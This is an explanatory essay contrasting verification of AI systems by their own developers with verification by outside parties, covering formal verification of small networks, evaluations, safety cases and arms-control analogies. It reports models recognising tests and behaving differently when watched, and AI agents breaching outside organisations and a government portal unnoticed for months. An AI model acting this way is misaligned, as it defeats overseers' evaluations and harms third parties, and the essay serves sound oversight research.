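# Internal and external verification of AI systems

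## Two meanings of verification

Verifying an artificial intelligence (AI) system means establishing whether it has a stated property, such as keeping medical records private or refusing to help with a crime. The word "verification" has two established meanings. Computer scientists use it for checks that people make on their own systems, while diplomats and regulators use it for checks on the claims of other parties who may have good reason to mislead them. Both groups now work on the same AI systems, and the statement "we can verify this model" may be true in one sense and false in the other.

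In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (2025), a short talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Robert Trager distinguishes the two meanings of verification. In the first, people question a system they control, asking, for example, "What were you doing last night?" Trager treats this as close to asking whether the builder built the system correctly. In the second, the verifier still wants to know whether the system has certain properties, but somebody else controls it and may be trying to signal that it does. This raises further technical problems in addition to those of the first.

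Trager speaks of "home system" and "remote system" verification, which the written summary of his talk calls "internal" and "external". The summary's terms are better because the difference is who controls the system, while "home" and "remote" suggest location. A developer checking its own model is doing internal verification even if the model runs on rented machines on another continent. Trager wants both kinds, and wants external verification mainly because competitors who cannot check one another may use every gain in safety to increase performance.

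### What there is to check

These AI models are very large mathematical functions. The computer converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with a much longer list of stored numbers called the model weights, and converts the result back into text. A large model has many billions of weights. A program sets them automatically during training by running the model on an enormous number of examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the developer stops training and keeps the weights fixed, unless it later trains the model a little further for a special purpose (fine-tuning).

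A model's weights are stored in a file, which developers guard because anyone with a copy can run the model. The file is also nearly unreadable. A programmer can read ordinary software line by line and see what it will do in a given case, but a model's behaviour is spread across billions of numbers, so people mostly have to run the model to learn how it behaves.

Training and running a model both take compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculation done on them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states might check one another, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate that creating the largest models of the time took tens of thousands of cutting-edge chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Once a developer releases such a model's weights, though, other people can make small changes to it on consumer hardware for thousands of dollars. Harack and colleagues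 think chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients, because chips are physical objects. The "system" in a verification question can therefore be a model, a training run, a data centre, or all the AI chips that a country owns.

### The sense from software engineering

*A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008), a chapter of a standard textbook, defines verification as checking an implementation against a specification. A specification states what the system is supposed to be or do, exactly enough that two people cannot disagree over whether a given behaviour is acceptable. The same design can be the implementation in one check and the specification in another. For example, an engineer may first check a detailed design against a general one, and later check the program code against the detailed design.

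The textbook distinguishes verification from validation, which compares a system, or the specification itself, with what people need. In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, Boehm (1984) expressed the difference as two questions, the form in which most engineers know it: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Books such as *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* still repeat them.

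A system can meet its specification and still fail to meet its users' needs. Barry Boehm, who worked at the American defence contractor TRW, described such a case in *Software Engineering* (1979). The programmers on an order-processing project worked in exemplary top-down style but spent too little effort deciding what belonged at the top. Their system was slower, more error-prone and more annoying to use than the clumsy manual procedure before it. In Boehm's view, an engineer who writes a correct program for whatever specification comes along has done only part of the job.

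The "I" in Boehm's two questions is the builder, and the questions mention no second party. Neither does Pezzè and Young's definition, which relates a system to a description of it. *Verification (glossary)*, in the systems engineers' handbook SEBoK, reprints several definitions from professional standards, one of which includes the remark that verification is "often an internal process". But the same definition also covers compliance with a regulation, and an outsider may well want to see the result of that verification.

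### The sense from arms control

Harack and colleagues define verification broadly, as any process that lets the states in an agreement judge whether the others are keeping to it. This definition includes a second party. Some of these processes, which they call unilateral verification, need no help from the state under scrutiny. Examples include satellite photography and espionage. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century also relied on unilateral verification. They had no provisions for inspection, because the governments thought it impossible to hide a fleet under construction. Missiles are easier to hide than battleships, and late in the Cold War new ways of verifying them helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

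When one side cannot see enough from outside, verification requires cooperation between a prover and a verifier. The prover controls the system and tries to show that it has the property or follows the rule. The verifier examines all the evidence it can get, including evidence the prover did not supply, and judges whether the claim is true. Harack and colleagues use "prover" only for states and let the verifier be another state or an international body, but the roles apply equally well to companies. Under many agreements, each party plays both roles, showing its own compliance while checking everyone else's.

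The usage has spread beyond treaties. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes verification as the ability of one party to confirm another's actions or claims. Its examples include details of training runs and the results of safety tests. In a post about Harack and Trager's study, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where they work, adds a condition that an ideal scheme would meet. It would show that the other side is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. The engineer's definition doesn't require this protection, because people who check their own system have no other side to keep secrets from.

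Both traditions hold that requirements must be checkable, and as far as the literature shows, neither borrowed the idea from the other. Boehm insisted on requirements that somebody can test. Harack and colleagues leave aside agreements that concern only beliefs or intentions, because breaking them need not leave any evidence that a verifier could in principle find. A promise to develop AI "in a responsible spirit" fails by either standard. The text of an agreement serves as the specification, and it also raises the question of validation, because a state may keep every rule of a treaty whose rules miss the danger that led the parties to negotiate.

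### The distinction stated exactly

A verification problem consists of a system *S*, a property *P*, the party *C* that controls *S*, and the party *V* that must be convinced that *S* has *P*. Verification is internal when *C* and *V* are the same party and external when they are different. Control means, roughly, that a party can run the system on any input, inspect its internals, read its records, change it and switch it off. Sometimes several parties hold some of these powers and none holds all, but in most real cases it is clear enough who controls the system.

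The definition does not depend on the property or the method. A model's developer and a foreign ministry may care about the same property and rely on the same test results, but those results are worth different amounts to each of them. When a developer has satisfied itself and then turns to a regulator, *S* and *P* stay the same but *V* changes, so the developer faces a second, external problem. Its solution to the first may help a lot or very little with the second.

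### One claim, two kinds of asker

Suppose the claim is that "this model gives no useful help with building a biological weapon", and the company that trained the model is the first to ask whether the claim is true.

The claim is not yet a specification. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, showed how to turn a vague requirement into a testable one. In his example, "real-time response" to queries becomes an answer within two seconds for one type of query, ten seconds for another and two minutes for a third. "Useful help" must be made testable in the same way. The company has to say whether it means useful to a beginner or to a trained virologist, and what the help is compared with, given that textbooks and search engines exist. It also has to say whether the claim covers the model only as the company sells it, or also after somebody has trained its refusals away.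 The resulting specification might be that biology graduates who have the model score no more than five points higher on a set planning task than graduates who have only the internet. Whether that is the right specification is a question of validation, and people can argue about it. Doing well on a planning task is very different from making a weapon, and a result for graduates may not carry over to experts.

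In internal verification, the company runs the trial itself, so it knows which weights it loaded. It can repeat the trial, retrain the model to check for capabilities masked by its refusals, and ask its own staff what went wrong. Serious doubts remain about the model and the quality of the trial, but nobody has an interest in hiding the answer from the people who asked.

Now suppose the question comes from a rival company that has agreed to hold back one of its own products for as long as the model meets the standard. The specification is unchanged, and the rival receives a report of the trial. But it cannot tell whether the weights tested were those of the model on sale, or whether the company ran five trials and reported the most flattering. A copy of the weights would settle much of this, but the weights are what the two firms compete over.

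A foreign government has all the rival's doubts and others as well. It may suspect that a military laboratory has a second model without the restraints, in which case the claim about "this model" would be true but irrelevant. Sending an inspector does not help much by itself because, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The government may also have its own secrets to protect, since its best test questions may draw on classified knowledge of weapons. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep at least part of their tests secret in any case, so that developers and other states have less chance to find ways around them.

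The company may have been honest throughout, and its claim correct. External verification can still fail if there is no way to show outsiders that the claim is true.

### Neighbouring terms

Several other words turn up in the same discussions, and writers sometimes use them as if they meant verification.

An evaluation, such as the graduates' trial, uses a sample of inputs to test what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations supply evidence for both kinds of verification, but ITU describes current ones as often no more than "spot-checks" that fail to rule out dangerous capabilities reliably. This is partly a limit of all testing, because passing tests guarantees that a program is correct only if the tests cover every possible case. Pezzè and Young illustrate this with a program that only adds two 32-bit whole numbers. It has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second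 would take nearly 600 years. (The textbook gives 30,000 years because of an error in the powers of ten.) A model that accepts a page of text has far more possible inputs.

An audit is an examination of an organisation's records, systems or practices against a standard, usually by people who did not do the work. Auditors who examined the company's trial records would be doing one part of an external verification, and the reliability of their finding would be limited by what they could access.

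Monitoring is ongoing observation, such as tracking what a data centre's chips are doing. Harack and colleagues count both monitoring and reporting as verification in the broad sense, though they use the word mainly for the more robust mechanisms. Distinguishing monitoring from verification is useful because a verifier still has to judge whether the recorded activity amounts to compliance.

Certification follows verification. A recognised body declares that a system or an organisation meets a standard, so that customers and officials can rely on the declaration instead of repeating the checks. A certificate for the company's model would be only as reliable as the verification it was based on.

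Transparency is the disclosure of information, to the public or to chosen outsiders. It may help a verifier, but more disclosure does not always help more. A company can publish hundreds of pages about its safety tests that no outsider can confirm. At the other extreme, Harack and colleagues describe an ideal form of computing in which the prover can demonstrate that all its computations followed the rules while keeping its data entirely private.

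## Verifying a system one controls

A developer that checks its own model has the weights, which determine the output for each input, apart from any randomness the developer adds on purpose. The most ambitious use of this access is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification on every input in a stated range. Engineers can produce such proofs for small neural networks. A tiny example shows how the proofs work and why they require more computation as networks grow.

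### A network small enough to check by hand

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which can be any number from 0 to 1. It computes two intermediate values and adds them:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Each intermediate value comes from a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. Running the network on x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2 gives 0.7, which is within the limit. A thousand more trials would also stay within it, but they would leave infinitely many pairs of inputs untried.

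*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the general problem, in which the verifying program has to show that no input from an allowed set leads to an output from an unsafe set. Here the allowed inputs fill a square with sides of length 1, and the unsafe outputs are all numbers above 1.5.

The method that takes the least computation is to bound each part separately. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, as does h₂. Their sum is at most 2, so y ≤ 2. This bound is true, but it doesn't settle whether y can reach 1.6. The method ignores the fact that both units depend on the same inputs: h₁ is 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and h₂ is then 0.

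Splitting the problem into cases recovers what was lost. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then x₂ − x₁ is zero or negative, so h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so y ≤ 1 everywhere and the specification holds.

The difficulty is the number of cases. A ReLU is either on, passing its number through, or off, giving 0. Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can handle quickly. But with *n* units there are up to 2ⁿ ways to fix them. Two units give four combinations, of which the example needed only two, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be on. Ten units give up to 1,024, and three hundred give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A clever program can discard most combinations without checking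 them, but there is no guarantee that it always will.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the difficulty lies in the problem itself. Checking a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick (here, by running the network on the suspect input), but no known method always finds an answer, or rules one out, without the work growing impractically fast as the problem gets larger. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

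A benchmark from a later competition illustrates the reason with random logic puzzles rewritten as ReLU networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions that some choice of true and false values may or may not satisfy, and its network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that could verify every network quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and computer scientists have looked for a fast general way to do that for half a century without finding one.

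### Collision avoidance, and what came after

The worst case is not necessarily typical. Katz and colleagues tried their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. An earlier design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because bad advice could still occur at inputs between those tested.

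Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the property. It starts with trial values for all the units, temporarily allows some to violate the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only when repairs to that unit keep failing. The researchers often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was enough for the program to settle the rest.

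The program proved that none of the 42 networks tested for this property ever advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead in the specified conditions. The proofs took under eight hours in total for one version of the property and about three and a half for another. A property about distant, slower intruders took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more. The program also found a fault, after about eleven hours, in one network that gave advice contradicting the original table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

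In one test, the specification itself turned out to be wrong, even though the system had only five inputs and five outputs and everyone understood its purpose. The researchers specified that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and slow. The program found violations in 35 of the 36 networks. The researchers later decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is distant.

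Even the successful proofs had two further limits. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their precautions did not guarantee correct results. They also proved facts only about the advice. Showing that an aircraft following it avoids a collision would also require a description of how aircraft move, which they left to later work.

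Researchers have been improving these methods in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that eleven teams entered thirteen programs in 2026. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The problems still include the aircraft networks. Some proofs about these networks originally took days, but the competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

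The winning program splits problems into cases, as in the hand-worked example, but it bounds each unit better by keeping a formula in terms of the inputs instead of just a lowest and a highest number. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. So h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When we add the two, x₁ and x₂ cancel and leave y ≤ 1, without any splitting into cases. This method does not always work so neatly, but it explains why programs with good bounds can avoid much of the splitting.

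Verification programs can have faults too. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, yet the organisers counted 94 answers by the fourth-placed program, and one by the winner, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Often nobody knows the right answer in advance, so one benchmark includes counterexamples placed where the usual search methods have trouble finding them, to catch programs that wrongly report a proof. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want the programs to output proofs that others can check.

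### The distance to a large language model

The competition's networks are small by the standards of the industry:

| Network in VNN-COMP 2026 | Number of weights | Typical property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | All points in a small region get the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | Advice is right throughout a range of encounters |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label |
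| Largest image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one pixel, several or all don't change the label |

Leading developers generally don't publish the size of their best models. A model with a trillion weights would be about 7,000 times as large as the biggest network in the competition. It would have about 13 million times as many weights as the larger of the two vision transformers, which may be the more telling comparison because large language models are transformers too. The benchmark's designers had reduced the number of layers in the vision transformers to make verification possible.

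The properties that can be verified are also modest. In one benchmark, researchers trained six image classifiers to sort thumbnail pictures into ten categories, using training designed to make the classifiers verifiable by a program. The most accurate classifier labels 85.37% of its test images correctly. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verification program α,β-CROWN certified 60.28% of the images, meaning that the label is correct and stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2 parts in 255. It ran out of time on 14.33%.

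The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to people's worries about chatbots. One of them recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. The researchers reworded such a question many times and used a separate language model to turn each rewording into a point with 30 coordinates. They then drew the smallest box containing all of these points and tried to prove that the classifier treats every point in the box as the same question. A successful proof covers the infinitely many points in the box, but not rewordings that land outside it, the language model that produced the coordinates, or the chatbot's reply.

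*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that can only run a language model and look at its answers. To be certain how the model behaves on all texts up to a given length, the verifier must, in the worst case, try roughly all of them. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. This limit doesn't directly apply to a developer, who can look inside the model. The paper's practical alternative is to make claims only about structured sets of inputs that a program can reason about as a whole, such as all texts that follow a certain grammar.

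Some researchers now apply formal methods to parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on attention scores inside GPT-2, a model of 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. Attention scores determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. For the first layer, the researchers examined five samples of text and 480 combinations of sample, position and attention head (a sub-unit of the layer), taking about one second per sample. They then extended the method to the second of GPT-2's twelve layers. This is progress on a model that people once used, but bounding the attention scores for small changes to five samples does not establish what the model will write.

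### Nobody can write "harmless" as a formula

Even if computers became fast enough to remove all these limits, the developer would still have to give the verifying program something to prove. For the aircraft networks, it was a statement about numbers, such as that one output is never the lowest when the five inputs lie in certain ranges. A language model also turns numbers into numbers, so "the model never produces this exact sentence" would be a usable specification, but "the model never helps anyone to build a biological weapon" would not, because it isn't a statement about numbers.

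Harm is hard to specify formally because it happens outside the model. The same explanation of how to grow a virus is ordinary teaching for one reader and a missing step towards causing harm for another, depending on what the reader knows, owns and does next. The model's weights don't contain that information. A list of forbidden phrases is exact but misses paraphrases. A second network trained to recognise dangerous answers can serve as the specification, and a proof would then show that the model never produces an answer the second network classifies as dangerous. This claim is precise, but it shows the model is safe only if the second network is right, and no one has a specification for that either.

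Developers can still prove narrower properties that matter. For example, they can write an exact rule that a program never sends data to an address outside an approved list, or never runs two motors against each other. Such rules apply to the software around a model, or to one action that the model can request. They can limit the damage from a model that nobody fully understands, but only the kinds of damage that someone anticipated and wrote a rule to prevent.

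### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to address the problem by including a model of the outside world in the proof. Their approach has three components. A *world model* describes the AI system's surroundings mathematically, so that one can calculate the consequences of a given output. A *safety specification* states which consequences are acceptable. A *verifier* checks that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

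*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, explains how people would use it. A powerful AI system's outputs would first go through the three components, and only those that passed would take effect. During operation, a monitor would compare events with the world model's predictions and hand control to a simpler, trusted system if the two diverged. Ammann regards passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as present-day or near-future uses.

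Critics mainly doubt the world model. Andrew Dickson, whose objections Ammann quotes, holds that any guarantee will "at best pertain only to severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers formally verified that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but they proved nothing about the landing, and a defective transistor could still have made the computer fail. Dickson adds that even perfect physical laws would be of little use without detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which cannot be obtained for a human body.

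Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model and that every model is imperfect, but she argues that a world model can be vague and still be true. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without anyone knowing the exact temperature or measuring every starting condition. Ammann wants world models that are sound, which in logic means that everything they conclude is true, and that leave room for whatever is uncertain. They can also ignore detail that doesn't matter. Her example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, but modelling it as three imaginary springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. She concedes that nobody had proved how large the error from this approximation could be.

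Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that this is unfair to the 2024 proposal, whose safety specifications may contain probabilities. Ammann likewise sees a range of possible guarantees between certainty and a rough estimate. One may prove that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that the chance of a component exceeding 15 degrees is at most 1%. A weaker guarantee is that a calculation would approach the right answer if it ran for long enough, since the answer at any given moment could still be wrong. The replies seem right on this point, at least about the 2024 paper, and a proven 1% limit would be very useful to a regulator.

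Another objection is that the guarantees would last only for short periods. Ammann thinks short guarantees can be enough when there is something safe to fall back on. In one design from control engineering, a capable but unproven controller runs a machine while a simple, proven one stands by. The verifier has to show repeatedly that the next couple of steps will leave the machine in a state from which the simple controller can recover, rather than show that the capable controller will always be safe. This suits a vehicle that can brake much better than it suits text, since nobody can take back instructions once somebody has read them.

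The main question is whether a world model can be sound and still precise enough to support a safety guarantee. The bound y ≤ 2 for the small network was sound, but too loose to prove that y ≤ 1.5. Similarly, "the reader may do anything at all with this answer" is a sound description of human behaviour, but no safety guarantee follows from it. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about biology. He compares what some of the proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that the function of much human RNA is still unknown.

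Ammann's case also depends on AI speeding up the work, and the evidence for this from 2026 is mixed. Vibecheck, the runner-up in that year's verification competition, settled 3,108 problems against the winner's 3,164. According to Ladner and colleagues, its creators built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. AI can evidently help to write good verifiers, but verifiers were never the critics' main concern, and there is less evidence on world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents should learn models of their surroundings that a program can analyse formally, and refine them as they act. The paper cites earlier results in which researchers could measure how far a learned model departs from the real environment, but it presents the complete system as a vision for the field.

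For machines in well-understood surroundings, the approach extends methods that engineers already trust. Despite his doubts, Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write formally verified software, though he denies that this replaces work on AI safety. Nobody has yet produced a world model or specification that would yield a useful guarantee for a general-purpose model that talks to millions of people.

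### What developers do instead

In practice, developers rely mostly on evaluations, and a result with no failures only limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* close to 3/*n*. So a developer that sees no failures in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the model then answers ten million similar requests, up to 10,000 failures would still be consistent with the tests.

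A failure rate measured in testing holds only for requests that resemble the tests. People who want dangerous help try one phrasing after another until something works, and they share what they find. A rate measured on typical requests may therefore be a poor estimate of how often a determined person will succeed.

Tests of capability have a different weakness, which is that a poor result is hard to interpret. In the biology graduates' trial from the previous section, if those with the model do much better, one well-run trial is enough to establish that the model can help. If they do no better, the model may lack the knowledge, or the graduates may have asked poor questions or had too little time. The model might also have done well with a search engine attached, or after a little fine-tuning on laboratory manuals. A better method of questioning can later raise the score without any change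 to the weights.

An evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but a claim of safety needs an upper bound. Developers try to close the gap by making the tests as favourable to the model as they can. They give it tools, allow it many attempts and train away its refusals. If it still scores well below the dangerous level, the developer has some reason to be confident that the model is safe. The strength of that reason depends on whether anyone outside has a better technique than those the developer tried, which the tests cannot show.

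#### When the model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Aircraft networks have to, because nothing in their five inputs distinguishes a test from a flight. A language model reads long passages of text, which may contain many clues that it is being tested, such as an invented company, an oddly convenient opportunity to cheat, or a request that no customer would make. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

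In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Other training methods may have different effects. The true rate may be higher, because such measurements can count only awareness that leaves a visible sign.

The number undermines the sampling argument, because the 3/*n* rule requires that tests and ordinary requests come from the same source. If a model can tell them apart and behaves better when it recognises a test, then 3,000 clean results describe only its behaviour in tests, and another 3,000 of the same kind will not help. More realistic tests would, but models are also getting better at noticing small clues. In the worst case, the model acts somewhat like a prover with reasons to mislead, even though the developer owns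 it.

#### Looking inside

This gives developers a reason to study a model's internal workings as well as its outputs. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out which internal computations produce a given behaviour, for example by switching off part of a model and seeing what changes. One advantage of controlling a model is being able to run such experiments, which an outsider who can only send it questions cannot do.

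The results are still hard to generalise. A researcher typically finds a mechanism by examining particular inputs, and may not know whether the same mechanism operates on others. The work on GPT-2 described above is an attempt to prove that a finding about one input holds for all the inputs close to it. For larger networks, exact answers quickly come to require too much computation, so verification programs usually use methods that never certify anything false but often reach no verdict, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* explains. For a model of current size, interpretability can support or weaken a suspicion that came from testing, but it can't yet show that the model lacks some dangerous tendency.

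#### Arguing from incomplete evidence

No single method is enough, so developers have to combine them. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The idea comes from older industries with dangerous equipment. In a safety case for the biological weapons claim, developers might argue that graduates gained little from the model in a trial, that fine-tuning to remove refusals did not change that result much, and that a filter blocks most dangerous requests. They would then have to explain why this evidence, taken together, is enough.

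The main benefit of a safety case is that it makes its assumptions visible. A reader can see, for example, that the argument depends on the filter and the model not failing on the same requests, and can ask for evidence. Ammann makes a similar point in favour of guaranteed safe AI, whose world models would at least make their assumptions explicit. But a safety case is still an argument, and people who want to release a product may find a weak one persuasive. In the collision-avoidance work, a counterexample from Reluplex showed that a property did not hold, whatever the engineers had hoped. A safety case has no equivalent check, so it depends on people being willing to reject a weak one.

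Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a document that describes a model, the tests it went through and the developer's conclusions. A recent example is Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it launched in September 2026. Anthropic can check the card against its own records, but readers elsewhere have only the document, unless an outside auditor has had access to more. A card can therefore record a careful internal verification but give a rival company very little it can use to verify the results.

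### What the agents did last night

Trager's example of a question to ask a system one controls was "What were you doing last night?" This looks much easier to answer than the questions above. It requires no definition of harm or claim about every possible input, because it concerns a limited number of past events on computers that the company runs or rents. If the company kept good records, they contain the answer.

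In 2026, AI companies had difficulty keeping track of what their own systems were doing. They were by then running many agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations in incidents dating back to April, three to four months earlier. The company must have found out some time before the disclosure, so the delay in discovery was shorter than that. OpenAI found out in August that its agents had accessed an Australian government portal in June, one to three months earlier.

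Two companies are a small sample, which excludes any undiscovered incidents. Still, both companies had everything that control was supposed to provide, including the power to read every record and switch the systems off. Records help only if somebody reads them and recognises what they show, and agents can produce far more than people have time to read. If an Australian official had asked OpenAI in July whether its agents had entered a government system, the company could have wrongly answered no in good faith.

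## What changes when someone else controls the system

An Australian official who doubted OpenAI's answer in July could have searched the government's own logs, but not OpenAI's. A verifier that doesn't control the system depends on the prover for much of its evidence, and it has to solve five problems that a developer checking its own model can mostly ignore. It has to show that the system it tests is the one in use (identity), that the prover has declared everything relevant (completeness) and that the evidence is real (authenticity). It also has to consider what the prover would gain by deceiving it (incentive) and how much the check will reveal (secrecy).

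### Identity

A test result applies to the system in use only if it is the same system and runs as it did in the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case in which the second condition failed. In American emissions tests, a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected the test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to a September 2015 notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

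Researchers at West Virginia University had published the discrepancy in 2014, after driving two Volkswagens on ordinary roads with portable equipment. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for an update that did not solve the problem. It confessed only when regulators threatened to withhold approval of the next year's cars. The researchers succeeded where more of the usual laboratory tests would have failed, because they could test the cars in conditions that the software did not recognise, and they did not need Volkswagen's help to do it. By contrast, outsiders can usually reach a leading AI model only through its developer's servers, so the developer could send a known inspector's requests to a different model.

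Meta's Llama 4 is a milder case, in which it is not clear that anyone broke a rule. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena, is based on users' votes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and chooses the more helpful one. LMArena turns the votes into Elo scores. In this system, borrowed from chess, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version".

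People could not download that version. LMArena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and criticised Meta for not making this clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the customised model consistently gave longer answers, with more formatting and many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version came 32nd when LMArena added it to the ranking, though Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* bases this figure only on a post on X.

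In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start his own company, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". It also reports him saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had little reason to be kind to Meta, but his account fits what LMArena had found.

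Hiding the models' names kept voters from favouring a company they liked, but it didn't show that the model they were voting on was the one Meta had released.

### Completeness

A declaration is complete if the prover has left out nothing relevant. Meta's use of the Arena also shows the problem of incomplete declarations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies 27 variants that Meta tested there privately before it released Llama 4, and reports that a handful of companies could test several variants privately and retract scores. Choosing the best score biases the result even if no score is falsified. Suppose that 27 variants are equally good, and that chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. A reader cannot correct for this without knowing about the other 26 variants.

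Omissions can also defeat random sampling, which otherwise works very well. Suppose the operator of a data centre agrees not to run a certain kind of training job, and gives a verifier a log of 100,000 jobs. Of these, 1,000, or 1%, break the rule. The verifier picks 300 at random and examines each one closely enough to recognise a violation. Each pick has a 99% chance of being an innocent job, so the chance that all 300 are innocent is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The verifier therefore finds at least one violation with probability

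1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The answer would be almost the same if the log contained ten million jobs and 1% of them still broke the rule. A verifier can therefore check a very large operation with modest effort.

If the operator leaves all 1,000 forbidden jobs out of the log, the verifier has no chance of finding one, even by examining all 99,000 jobs that remain. If the operator leaves out 900 of them, a random sample of 300 jobs will include a violation only about 26% of the time.

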